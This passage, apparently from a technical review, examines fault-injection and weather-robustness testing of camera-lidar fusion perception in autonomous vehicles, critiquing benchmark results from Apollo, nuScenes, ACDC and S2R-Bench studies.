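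If the person is walking towards the car's path at 1.5 metres a second, and will reach it in two seconds, when the car does, then after half a second they are 2.25 metres to the side and 22.5 metres ahead. Their bearing from the car is still 5.7 degrees. The frozen image therefore stays aligned with the lidar for the person the car is about to hit, but becomes misaligned for the bystander. A pedestrian who steps out during the freeze is not in the image at all. These three cases test a fusion model in quite different ways, and the protocol above uses the last.

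None of this would change average precision (AP) much. nuScenes has labels every half second, so the freeze covers about one of the 40 labelled frames in a 20-second scene. Even if the detector found nothing in that frame, AP would fall by only about 2.5%. The test needs labels for every image and a failure rule that applies to single events.

It also needs many repeats. If none of 200 independent pairs fails, the true failure rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence (3 divided by 200). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs without a failure.

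### Twenty-four faults in Baidu's Apollo

Tian and colleagues applied their rule to Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo fuses camera and lidar data and already runs in commercial services. They examined each sensor's components and modelled 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults. They ran 100 simulated scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times. A violation was a collision, obstructing another road user, speeding, running a red light, or failing to reach a destination that the fault-free car reached.

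| Sensor part | Faults, with the average number of violations |
|---|---|
| Camera body | Turned 0.6, shifted 0.6, dirt inside 0.4 |
| Camera lens | Broken 34.2, covered 25.8, mud spots 24.9, snow 22.6, raindrops 10.2, ice 2.7, dust 1.8, brightness change 0.5, mist 0.2 |
| Image sensor and processor | Colour noise 33.3, overexposure 28.1, blur 25.0 |
| Camera colour filter | White balance shift 9.4 |
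| Lidar housing | Turned 95.0, shifted 90.6 |
| Lidar receiver | Electromagnetic interference 87.4, crosstalk 78.6 |
| Lidar scanner | Rain, snow or mud on the surface 85.8 |
| Lidar processing unit | Strong light 65.7, circuit noise 51.0 |
| Lidar emitter | Lost beams 60.8 |

These counts come from a search for harmful fault settings, so they are not failure probabilities. A genetic algorithm varied each fault's settings to bring the car closer to a collision and further from its fault-free path. A fault counts as dangerous in a scenario if more than five of the settings tried cause a violation, so 95.0 seems to mean that the fault met this threshold in 95 of 100 scenarios. A randomly chosen fault would do less harm, and Tian and colleagues found fewer violations when they sampled the settings at random.

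Box-based benchmarks can miss errors caused by white balance faults. Apollo classified green traffic lights as red and stopped at the junction when the image had a reddish cast, and it classified yellow lights as green and drove through when the cast was yellowish. KITTI and nuScenes score boxes around road users, so neither mistake would have changed a detection score.

Tian and colleagues attribute the lower counts for lost beams and circuit noise to slow ageing, which they say lets the system adapt. But their experiment injected fully developed faults into short simulated runs, so it could not have tested adaptation over months. A simpler explanation is that a lidar with fewer beams still puts the remaining points in the right place.

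Tian and colleagues also ran Apollo on the matching corruptions from Gao and colleagues, with the same scenarios and search. Image noise caused 18.6 violations, compared with 33.3 under their own fault model, and spatial misalignment caused 52.5, compared with 95.9. They take the higher counts as a sign of a more effective test, which is fair if the goal is to find weaknesses. But wider parameter ranges would also raise the counts, so the difference doesn't show that their faults are closer to real ones, although they did reproduce some of the violations on a real car.

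### Misalignment depends on the axis and on which sensor moved

The largest contrast in the Apollo results is between a turned camera (0.6 violations) and a turned lidar (95.0). If only the angle between the two sensors mattered, these numbers should be similar.

Gao and colleagues studied misalignment in seven fusion systems for three tasks: object detection, tracking, and depth completion, which fills in a distance for every pixel. They score robustness as the share of clean performance that remains, from 0 to 1. (FConv here is Frustum ConvNet, not the Focals Conv of earlier sections.)

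| System | Task | Fusion | 1° about X | 1° about Y | No camera | No lidar | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | Detection | Deep | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.98 |
| FConv | Detection | Weak | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| CLOCs | Detection | Late | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| JMODT | Tracking | Deep | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.86 |
| DFMOT | Tracking | Late | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
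| TWISE | Depth | Deep | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.95 |
| MDANet | Depth | Deep | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.49 |

A rotation of 1 degree about the Y axis left EPNet with 9% of its clean score, while the same angle about X or Z left it with 80%. Half a degree about Y removed more than half of its score. At 2 degrees about Y, six of the seven systems scored zero and CLOCs scored 0.06. (Gao and colleagues write that five systems scored zero, but their table shows six.) A benchmark that reports only "1 degree of misalignment" omits the rotation axis, which is the most important part of the setting.

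The results for rotations about X and Z are almost identical in every system, which is odd. A rotation about the direction in which the camera points only turns the image, so objects near the centre barely move, while a rotation about either of the other two axes shifts everything in view. One axis should therefore be mild and two harsh, but Gao and colleagues found two mild axes and one harsh one. The axis letters don't settle which rotation is which, because in KITTI Y points left for the lidar and down for the camera. Naming each rotation as pitch, yaw or roll would remove the doubt.

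Some of this loss is probably unrelated to fusion. If a lidar is rotated horizontally by 1 degree and the software does not correct for it, a car 30 metres away appears about half a metre to one side. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the overlap with the true box (intersection over union) is at best 1.28 / 2.32 = 0.55, below KITTI's threshold of 0.7 even if the detector works perfectly. Rotating the camera does not have this effect when the lidar supplies the positions.

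Yu and colleagues reported results that fit this explanation. They left the lidar unchanged and gave each camera a random calibration error of 1 to 5 degrees and 0.5 to 1 centimetre. On nuScenes-R, the fault set they built from nuScenes, BEVFusion fell only from 67.9 to 67.4 mAP and TransFusion from 66.9 to 66.5. The older fusion model MVX-Net fell from 61.0 to 50.8, and the camera-only DETR3D from 34.9 to 24.2. A protocol therefore has to state which sensor moved, as well as the axis and the angle.

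Timing errors also do more harm in lidar data than in camera data. Gao and colleagues delayed one sensor's data by 0.1 to 0.5 seconds in the two tracking systems. A lidar delay of 0.3 seconds cut their scores to about 0.4, while the same camera delay lowered them by only 10% to 20%. When Yu and colleagues froze half of all frames, BEVFusion dropped to 34.4 mAP with frozen lidar data but stayed at 66.2 with frozen images. They tested nine shares of frozen frames, both scattered and consecutive, and accuracy fell in proportion to the share. A benchmark can therefore test a single share, but the share doesn't capture how long each freeze lasts.

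### Losing part or all of a sensor

All seven systems that Gao and colleagues tested scored zero without lidar. Without the camera, the outcome depended on the type of fusion. The four deep-fusion systems kept between 13% and 58%, although the depth-completion scores use a normalised error and are not comparable with the others. The weak-fusion system FConv detected nothing, because it relies on image boxes to guide it.

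The late-fusion systems also scored zero, although their lidar detectors were still working. CLOCs looks for candidates on which the two detectors agree, and without the camera there are none. Running two detectors provides a backup only if the merging step accepts a confident result from just one of them.

Gao and colleagues tested this by adding a shortcut that lets confident lidar detections into the final list. With the camera off, the CLOCs score rose by 0.94, almost to its clean level. For FConv, they trained a second 2D detector on lidar points projected into a front view, and the score rose by 0.99. Neither repair helped when the lidar was off, because neither made it possible to find objects in 3D from images alone.

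Gao and colleagues simulated partial data loss by deleting random pixels or lidar points. With 75% of the pixels deleted, four of the seven systems scored below 0.2. MDANet did worse with half or three quarters of its pixels missing than with no image at all. A real camera is more likely to lose a block or row of pixels, or a whole frame. Scattered black pixels look more like extreme noise, so this test probably measures the effect of misleading data more than missing data.

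Gao and colleagues conclude that deep fusion withstands blur and image noise better than the other designs. The blur results support this, since all four deep-fusion systems kept at least 81% of their performance and the other three kept at most 76%. The noise results are less clear, because MDANet, also a deep-fusion system, had the lowest score of the seven. The table's summary also wrongly gives the average robustness over all the corruptions as 0.67, when the seven systems' scores average 0.79.

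Yu and colleagues propose the useful standard that a fusion model that loses one sensor should do no worse than a model built for the other sensor alone. The fusion models they tested without any lidar points failed this standard, scoring zero. In the less severe nuScenes-R test, which removes the lidar points from half of the objects, TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 34.6, or 52% of its original score. A detector would score about the same if it missed every object without lidar points, even those in plain view of a camera.

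*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* presents a newer detector, Grace-BEV, which has two ways of placing image features on the overhead map. One uses lidar for depth and the other uses only the image. A small network sets the weight of each based on the lidar features. The lidar-guided route's weight averages 0.81 on clean data and 0.49 when the lidar is off.

| Model (nuScenes, mAP) | Clean | No lidar | No cameras |
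|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| BEVFusion-AD with Grace-BEV | 69.2 | 34.7 | 65.7 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

Grace-BEV meets the standard of Yu and colleagues. Without lidar, the full model scores 32.8, against 32.6 for its camera-only part as a separate detector. Without cameras, it scores 63.6, against 56.3 for the lidar-only CenterPoint. CMT, MoME and MEFormer score higher without lidar but have about twice as many parameters as the version of Grace-BEV built on BEVFusion-MIT.

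Even the best model loses more than 40% of its accuracy without lidar. Whether that counts as graceful degradation depends on what the car does next, since a score of 41 might be enough for pulling over but far too low for continuing at full speed. The tests also assume the sensor has already failed, so none of them measures the first second after it stops or what happens when it comes back.

### Two faults at once

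Liu and colleagues paired camera faults with lidar faults. Their six detectors kept only 62% to 72% of their NDS in a camera crash and 45% to 74% with incomplete lidar echoes. These losses contradict the paper's description of the effect of a single camera crash or of incomplete echoes as minimal.

A pair of faults is especially dangerous if it lowers the score more than the two faults would if their effects were unrelated. If one fault leaves 70% of the score and the other leaves 60%, a simple estimate for both is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. The next table compares this kind of estimate with the measured result for a camera crash combined with missing lidar beams. GeMap and MapTR draw a map of lane lines, road edges and crossings from the sensor data, rather than detecting objects.

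| Model | Camera crash | Missing beams | Estimate for both | Measured for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 71.7% | 65.2% | 46.7% | 47.7% |
| IS-Fusion | 69.2% | 47.4% | 32.8% | 38.1% |
| TransFusion | 71.5% | 39.8% | 28.5% | 37.9% |
| BEVFusion | 64.5% | 30.3% | 19.5% | 30.3% |
| MapTR | 62.6% | 63.3% | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| GeMap | 46.4% | 89.0% | 41.3% | 32.4% |

For the detectors, the paired faults are no worse than estimated. Each figure averages three severity levels, and pairing heavy faults with heavy ones would by itself push the measured value slightly above the estimate. For the map models, the paired faults are clearly worse than estimated. Missing lidar beams lower GeMap's score by only 11% when the cameras work, but by 30% of what is left once the cameras have crashed. The working cameras had masked GeMap's sensitivity to missing beams, and exposing this kind of weakness is the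 best reason to test faults in pairs.

The BEVFusion row looks like a mistake. In all six pairs, its score with both faults matches its score with the lidar fault alone to within 0.01 points, although a camera crash alone lowers its NDS by more than a third. Perhaps the paired runs never included the camera fault, or the images were already missing from the lidar-fault runs.

Studies disagree more about the effect of missing cameras. TransFusion kept 98% of its NDS when Yu and colleagues removed every camera except the front one, and 95% in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* with no cameras. It kept an average of 72% in the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, which removes two, four or five cameras. The clean scores are nearly equal, so the models are probably very similar. The studies may handle the missing input differently, for example by supplying a black image,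 a grey one or none. A network can react very differently to each, so the protocol has to specify which one it used.

Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, provide another example. They report exactly the same MapTR scores as Liu and colleagues for fog, snow, motion blur and both kinds of misalignment. But MapTR keeps 78.7% in their camera crash and 62.6% in Liu and colleagues' version. In a lidar fault that both groups call "cross sensor", it keeps 98.5% in Hao and colleagues' test and 63.3% in Liu and colleagues'. Hao and colleagues describe their camera crash as a complete loss of images, which should be harsher than losing some of the views, yet MapTR scores higher in it.

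Training a model against one fault can also make it less robust to another. Hao and colleagues trained MapTR with one sensor's features randomly missing. Its score under the camera-crash corruption rose from 78.7% to 82.2%, but under spatial misalignment it fell from 69.1% to 57.1%. The average over all 13 corruptions rose only from 69.5% to 70.0%.

Tian and colleagues combined faults only when the same event could cause them, such as a bumpy road shifting both sensors or a strong light blinding both. They found that when rain or snow affected one sensor, the other still provided enough data for Apollo to compensate, but that strong light on both greatly increased the number of violations.

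### Errors injected into the object list

A tester can skip the sensors and falsify the list that perception sends to the planner. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, using a simulated junction where a car has to find a gap between five crossing vehicles that have right of way. They call the false entries hallucinations. They analysed 8,695 normal runs and 9,661 with the injection module on.

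The main measure is the odds ratio, which is the odds of a collision when the module is on divided by the odds when it is off. About 1% of normal runs ended in a collision, and the overall odds ratio was 3.1.

| Injected error | Odds ratio for a collision |
|---|---|
| Vehicle missing from the list | 5.2 |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 |
| All positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 |
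| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 |
| Data late by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.8 |
| All distances wrong by the same proportion | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The results depend heavily on the scene, so the table is not a general ranking of perception errors. A rotation of 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while rotations to the left made no significant difference. A false or missing entry for the third crossing vehicle made collisions less likely than normal.

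A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. A vehicle crossing at the scenario's top speed of 54 km/h travels 4.4 metres during the shorter delay and 8.7 metres during the longer one. The average closest distance in normal runs was 8.6 metres, so the vehicle can cover that whole distance during the longer delay. A half-second freeze of one camera is milder, because the lidar keeps working and the images recover, but it is close to the range where delays start to affect collisions at this junction.

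Nascimento and colleagues also report that the closest distance shrank by 1.6 metres on average with the module on. The injected errors can't fully explain this, so something else must have differed when the module was on. In the "permanent" runs, a single random draw at the start determined whether the software injected an error, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. On average, about 82% of those runs contained no error and should have had the normal distance of 8.62 metres. Those runs alone would contribute 7.05 metres to the average. The reported average for all permanent runs is 6.89 metres, so the runs with an error would need a negative average distance.

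The collision results are more believable because the effect grows with the injection probability, from no significant change at 1% and 5% to an odds ratio of 8.5 at 50%. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that later studies report how many errors actually occurred, a count that would help here. A better control would be a run with the module on and nothing injected.

Injecting errors into the object list takes few resources and works with any perception stack, including one whose faults nobody has studied. It shows which errors the planner can tolerate, but not whether mud on a lens would produce those errors. Real faults also create patterns of errors, such as the loss of every distant object on one side, that a tester who removes one vehicle at a time may never try.

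Injecting faults at the sensor, by contrast, tests the whole path from fault to error, and it can reveal that a missing camera image causes a late-fusion system to discard good lidar detections. But the result applies to one stack, and the tester learns little about the planner from a fault that the stack handles well. The two methods work best in sequence. Testers can inject sensor faults to learn which errors the object list will contain, then inject those errors in large numbers to test the planner.

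### Where the faults and their rates come from

All of these studies rely at least partly on their authors' judgement. Yu and colleagues have the strongest claim to field evidence, since they collected noisy cases from real autonomous vehicles. To simulate a dirty lens, they made masks from photographs of mud spots on a transparent film, and they show a real scan in which a black car in the rain returned almost no points. But they also cite their own experience as a source, and although they say the faults are rare, they apply each one to the whole dataset as an extreme test.

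Tian and colleagues derived their faults from an analysis of how each component can fail, a standard method in safety engineering. This method is good at producing a complete list of faults but does not give their frequencies. They say that simultaneous faults in several sensors are rare but give no rate, and they acknowledge that the results may depend on the range of settings allowed for each fault. Gao and colleagues justify misalignment by citing vibration and temperature changes, which explain why sensors move but not why 2 degrees is a sensible limit. Nascimento and colleagues used crash reports filed with the US road safety regulator, but only to choose a junction as their scene. Those reports do not show how often perception failed in each way.

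Without knowing how often each fault occurs, a tester can find weaknesses but can't say which to fix first. Turning the lidar caused 95.0 violations in Apollo and covering the camera lens caused 25.8. Assuming those counts are proportional to the real danger of each fault, a covered lens would cause more violations overall if it happened four times as often as a turned lidar. Dirt on a lens may well be far more common than that. Maintenance logs and warranty claims could supply these rates if they also record how long the vehicles had been in use and in what conditions.

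## Simulated weather compared with real weather

A fog score on nuScenes-C is useful to a carmaker only if it helps predict performance in real fog. Simulated fog can match real fog in three ways: the data may look similar, models may rank in the same order, or each model may lose the same share of its accuracy. A simulator can get one of these right and the others wrong. Suppose two detectors score 80 and 70 in clear weather, 60 and 50 in simulated fog, and 30 and 20 in real fog. The simulated ranking is correct, but each detector loses 50 points in real fog and only 20 in the simulation. A buyer could still use the simulated scores to choose between the detectors, but an engineer could not rely on them to decide whether the car may drive in fog.

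### Classifiers that recognise fog

Gao and colleagues checked whether their simulated weather looks real. They trained classifiers on real camera and lidar data to tell foggy or rainy scenes from clear ones, then ran them on the simulated data. Averaged over five training runs, the classifiers recognised 98.6% of the simulated fog and 98.0% of the simulated rain. A plot of the classifiers' internal features also showed similar distributions for real and simulated scenes.

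The result rules out obvious failures, such as fog so faint that a network classifies it as clear weather. But a classifier needs only one cue to separate fog from clear weather. If low contrast is enough, even a flat grey layer over the image will pass. The classifier also outputs "fog" whether visibility is 50 metres or 500, so the check can't confirm the fog's density. The plot adds little, because its features come from the same classifiers.

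A harder test would train a classifier to tell simulated fog from real fog in similar scenes. If it did no better than guessing, the simulation would be much more convincing. But the test wouldn't run a detector on either kind of fog, so the ranking of detectors and the size of their performance loss would remain unknown. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, has the same limit. It keeps two image statistics for synthetic rain, and two for snow, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real bad-weather photographs, and notes that this checks appearance but not whether robustness rankings transfer.

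### Ranking models in synthetic and real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic corruptions rank image segmentation models in the same order as real conditions do. They list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the network that extracts features), all trained on the clear street scenes of Cityscapes. They scored each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real street images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. They then correlated the two sets of scores.

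| Synthetic corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation | 95% interval for 26 independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The ranges in the last column come from the standard formula for a correlation. They are probably too narrow, because the models aren't independent. For example, six of them are different sizes of one design.

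In Agnihotri and colleagues' results, synthetic fog scores account for about 12% of the variation in real fog scores (a correlation of 0.349, squared). Synthetic brightness scores account for 7% of the variation in real night scores, which is unsurprising because brightening an image is a poor way to imitate darkness. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers therefore do not need to photograph real bad weather.

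The correlation of 0.759 for the mean is much stronger, but it may have little to do with weather. The models range from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023), and better models tend to score higher on everything. Comparing ACDC scores with clean Cityscapes scores would settle this. If clean scores predict ACDC results equally well, the 15 corruptions add nothing to the ranking.

The snow result is also a reason not to judge a simulator by eye. Synthetic snow worked well for ranking the models, although Agnihotri and colleagues say it looks different from real snow to people. Frost, which overlays a picture of frost on the scene, correlated more strongly with real fog than synthetic fog did, but their intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

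The same group repeats the proxy claim in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, which covers 76 segmentation models. The paper tests object detectors only on synthetic corruptions, so it offers no evidence that the claim holds for detection. It seems safe to make the narrower claim that averaging over many corruptions can weed out poor segmentation models before anyone pays for real data.

### How much accuracy rain takes away

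nuScenes contains real rain, so Dong and colleagues could score their ten detectors on its rainy frames as well as in simulated rain. This table shows changes computed from their mAP scores, comparing simulated rain with the full clean test set, real rain with sunny frames, and night with day.

| Model | Sensors | Simulated rain, mAP | Real rain, mAP | Change in simulated rain | Change in real rain | Change at night |
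|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Both | 66.13 | 68.71 | −3% | +2% | −42% |
| TransFusion | Both | 65.35 | 66.62 | −2% | +1% | −37% |
| FUTR3D | Both | 58.40 | 65.73 | −9% | +3% | −40% |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 56.08 | 54.20 | −5% | −3% | −45% |
| SSN | Lidar | 46.50 | 44.23 | 0% | −6% | −48% |
| PointPillars | Lidar | 27.71 | 27.12 | 0% | −2% | −32% |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 24.97 | 43.95 | −40% | +7% | −49% |
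| DETR3D | Camera | 20.39 | 36.25 | −41% | +6% | −54% |
| PGD | Camera | 13.51 | 22.32 | −42% | −3% | −53% |
| FCOS3D | Camera | 13.00 | 23.18 | −46% | −3% | −50% |

The only large effect that simulated rain predicts is a 40% to 46% loss for camera-only models, and real rain causes no such loss. BEVFormer scores 24.97 in simulated rain, 43.95 in real rain and 41.02 in sunshine. Lidar and fusion models have fairly close scores in the two kinds of rain. Dong and colleagues describe the two kinds as largely consistent, except for camera-only models, and take the results as proof that their benchmarks are valid. But the agreement for lidar and fusion models is a weak test of the simulator, because rain has almost no effect on their scores in either case.

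Across the ten models, the correlation between the change in performance in simulated rain and the change in real rain is −0.30. With so few models, the true correlation could easily be zero, but the result provides no evidence that simulated rain identifies the detectors whose performance drops in real rain.

Dong and colleagues also say that the relative performance of the models is consistent. This is mostly true, though PointPillars ranks above BEVFormer and DETR3D in simulated rain but below them in real rain. The clean scores rank all ten models in exactly the same order as the real-rain scores, so they are a slightly better guide to that ranking than the simulated-rain scores.

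The mismatch is probably partly because the models were trained on real rain from nuScenes and never on simulated rain. The grey layer over every simulated rain image probably contributes too. The frames' rain labels don't give a rainfall rate, so the real rain may also have been lighter than the simulated average.

CenterPoint scores 56.00 on sunny frames and 54.20 on rainy ones, but 59.28 on the two together. A combined score would normally fall between the separate scores, as it does for most of the other models. The weather results may come from a different trained copy of CenterPoint, in which case its 5% loss in simulated rain may not be real.

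The comparison includes no real snow or fog, so it can't show whether the collapse of the camera-only models in simulated snow is realistic.

### Why a lidar-only detector does worse at night

CenterPoint's mAP falls 45%, from 56.69 by day to 30.98 at night. It uses lidar, which supplies its own light, and no camera, so something other than darkness must account for most of that loss.

The most likely explanation is that the night frames show different scenes and objects. nuScenes covers Boston and Singapore, and if the night drives come mainly from one city, the streets and traffic differ as well as the lighting. The mix of object classes matters even more, because nuScenes averages AP over ten classes. If three of them never appear in the night frames and the scoring code gives each of those an AP of zero, even a perfect detector could score no more than 70, and an ordinary one would lose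 roughly 30% of its score without making more mistakes. Counting the objects of each class by day and by night would show how much of the loss this explains.

Lidar-only models can also serve as a rough control for the cameras. On average they keep 58.5% of their daytime mAP at night, while the camera-only models keep 48.5%, a loss of 51.5%. If everything about the night scenes other than light affects both equally, darkness itself reduces the cameras' mAP by about 17% (1 − 48.5/58.5). That assumption is shaky because cameras and lidars are good at finding different classes, but the estimate is still better than attributing the whole loss to darkness.

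Confounding can also hide a loss. BEVFormer's gain in real rain may come from easier objects in the rainy scenes rather than from better images. It might have scored even higher on the same scenes in dry weather.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, had the same difficulty with 2D detectors. They trained five models on clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K, tested them on ACDC, and found losses of up to 62.9% at night. Because the test images come from a different dataset, with other streets and cameras, this design doesn't isolate the effect of the environment, although they say it does. Clear-weather images from ACDC would have been a better baseline.

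The object counts in the ACDC images also differ by weather condition. The 490 fog images contain 401 trucks and 23 buses, and the 487 night images contain 22 trucks and 57 buses. Mahin and colleagues average over four classes with equal weight, so finding or missing one bus in fog can change the score by about a point, compared with about a hundredth of a point for one car. They report that buses are the class most sensitive to weather, which may partly reflect how few buses there are. The rain set has 1,661 images, more than three times as many as any other set. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, nevertheless describes ACDC's weather categories as evenly distributed.

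Their formula for performance loss also counts every improvement as zero. On nuScenes, it would have hidden BEVFormer's 7% gain in rain, which is the best clue that the rainy and sunny scenes are not comparable.

### Four toolkits and one winter in Beijing

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *S2R-Bench* to compare simulated sensor problems with real ones. They drove one car, fitted with a camera, an 80-beam lidar and two radars, about 700 kilometres around Beijing between 13 December 2023 and 18 January 2024. They labelled 151 sequences of about 20 seconds each, a total of 10,117 frames. These include 2,206 frames in light snow, 1,198 in moderate snow, 1,604 in fog and 600 in strong light. The other problem categories are tunnels, blurred images and bumps that briefly misaligned the sensors.

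They then applied four corruption toolkits to clean sequences from the same car: *MultiCorrupt*, *Robo3D*, RoboDepth (which alters only images) and one by Dong and colleagues. The next table shows AP for cars of moderate difficulty, using detectors trained on clean data, PointPillars for lidar and SMOKE for camera. Simulated scores are listed in the order Dong, *MultiCorrupt*, *Robo3D* for lidar and Dong, *MultiCorrupt*, RoboDepth for camera.

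| Condition | Lidar, real | Lidar, simulated | Camera, real | Camera, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 54.1 | 25.6, 33.2, 15.1 | 25.2 | 21.8, 31.4, 23.1 |
| Moderate snow | 58.2 | 22.7, 33.2, 18.6 | 9.1 | 15.4, 22.4, 16.4 |
| Fog | 37.6 | 24.4, 24.4, 24.4 | 7.9 | 29.9, 22.7, 30.6 |
| Strong light | 31.1 | 24.6, 33.2, 33.2 | 22.4 | 15.5, 16.5, 31.5 |
| Tunnel | 67.4 | 34.4, 33.9, 33.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
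| Misalignment | 40.2 | 3.7, 6.8, 5.2 | 15.8 | 38.8, 38.8, 38.8 |
| Blurred image | Not tested | Not tested | 15.0 | 23.3, 29.6, 28.6 |

Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if its score is within 30% of the real one. This standard is generous, since a simulated score of 38 would count as a match for a real score of 54. Yet only three of the 18 lidar scores and four of the 18 camera scores in the table meet it.

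The score 33.20 appears five times in the lidar column. Brightening an image can't affect a detector that uses only lidar, so 33.20 is almost certainly the score on clean data. Three lidar scores meet the 30% standard, all for strong light. Two of them are 33.20, so those two matches seem to come from uncorrupted data.

A bigger problem is that the real and simulated scores come from different scenes. PointPillars scores 54.05 in real light snow and 33.20 on clean data. Snow doesn't help a lidar, so the snowy scenes must have been much easier than the clean ones. For lidar, the gap between the real and simulated scores may therefore reflect the choice of scenes more than the realism of the simulated snow.

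The camera results in fog are more informative. *Robo3D* doesn't alter images, so SMOKE's constant score of 38.78 under that toolkit is its clean score. The score is 80% lower in real fog but only 21% to 41% lower in simulated fog. The foggy scenes don't seem to have been unusually hard, because PointPillars did slightly better in them than on the clean data. All three toolkits therefore seem to have made camera fog too mild, the opposite of the error with rain on nuScenes. However, Wang and colleagues drew the labels from the lidar data, so a car that the lidar missed in fog may have no label, which would inflate PointPillars' score.

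Training on the real bad-weather recordings raised the camera-based detector SMOKE's score in real fog from 7.90 to 21.54, but lowered PointPillars' score from 37.63 to 31.32. The training and test data came from the same car and the same five weeks, so SMOKE's improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

The results for models trained on simulated data are less trustworthy. Wang and colleagues report that PointPillars, trained this way, scores exactly the same in *Robo3D*'s fog as in real fog. But ten of the twelve lidar scores in that row match, to two decimals, those listed for a different toolkit and a model trained on clean data, so a copying error is much more likely than a perfect simulation. SMOKE scored below 10 in every condition after training on simulated images, so its similar scores on real and simulated data only show that it failed on both.

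S2R-Bench covers one vehicle, one city and part of one winter, and has no rain category. Even if its tables had no errors, it could not show whether a simulator tuned to Beijing's snow would also work for wetter snow or a different lidar.

### What simulation offers and what it leaves out

The best argument for simulation is that it provides clean and corrupted versions of the same scene. Pairing them isolates the effect of the corruption and requires far fewer scenes. Suppose a detector's score varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 20 points. Comparing 150 clear scenes with 150 different rainy ones gives a standard error of 20 × √(2/150) = 2.3 points. If the same 150 scenes are used in both conditions, and their clear and rainy scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 20 × √(2 × 0.1/150) = 0.7 points. Reaching that precision without pairs would take ten times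 as many scenes.

Simulated weather is also easier to control. An engineer can repeat simulated rain at 5 and then 10 millimetres an hour, but can't schedule natural rain. *WeatherGen* (2025), which generates bad-weather lidar scans with a neural network, says that building a real set of about a thousand such frames takes years. Some public sets are tiny, such as Foggy Driving, which has 101 images according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026).

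However, a simulator contains only the effects its programmers thought of. Wang and colleagues point to ice and water droplets on the sensors and to snow-covered cars. These cars are especially difficult because snow changes their outline, their colour and how they reflect a laser, and a program that adds falling flakes to a clean scan can't reproduce those changes. Lorries also throw up spray, wipers cross the camera's view and wet roads reflect headlights, often all at once. Corruption benchmarks mostly leave these effects out, so a good score is no evidence that a perception system will work with an iced-over lens.

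Real recordings also have gaps. *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) reviews several datasets for use in tracking. It finds that SemanticSTF, a point-by-point labelling of the bad-weather dataset Seeing Through Fog, lacks labels for continuous frames, and that the Canadian winter dataset CADC needs further screening because of sparse scans and hidden objects. Labelling is hardest in the worst weather because people have to mark objects they can barely see.

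Simulated weather can also be useful for training without being a good test. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) reports that training on simulated snow made lidar detectors more robust on real CADC snow, while adding real CADC scans to clear-weather training data greatly improved detection of every class. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors trained with its simulated data performed comparably to ones trained on real data. Both results suggest that the simulations reproduce some features of real snow. Neither shows that a detector's score on simulated snow predicts its score on real snow, which would require testing many detectors on both.

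### Matched routes and artificial rain

Driving the same route in different weather gives real data some of the benefit of simulated pairs. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a small dataset built this way. A car with five cameras covered four kinds of route (campus, highway, residential and rural) in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. The dataset has these 24 combinations plus a 25th, the campus in sufficient light. Only the campus has this baseline, so the dataset can't be used to measure how much fog reduces accuracy on the highway. Traffic also changes between drives, so the pairs match less closely than simulated ones.

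Test tracks and halls with sprinklers use real water and keep the scene fixed, but the actual rainfall can differ from the nominal setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from two European facilities. At CARISSMA, settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour produced 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. At PAVIN, settings of 17 and 175 produced 19 and 139. CARISSMA's shortfall grew with the setting, so a curve of accuracy against nominal rainfall would make a detector look more robust than it is.

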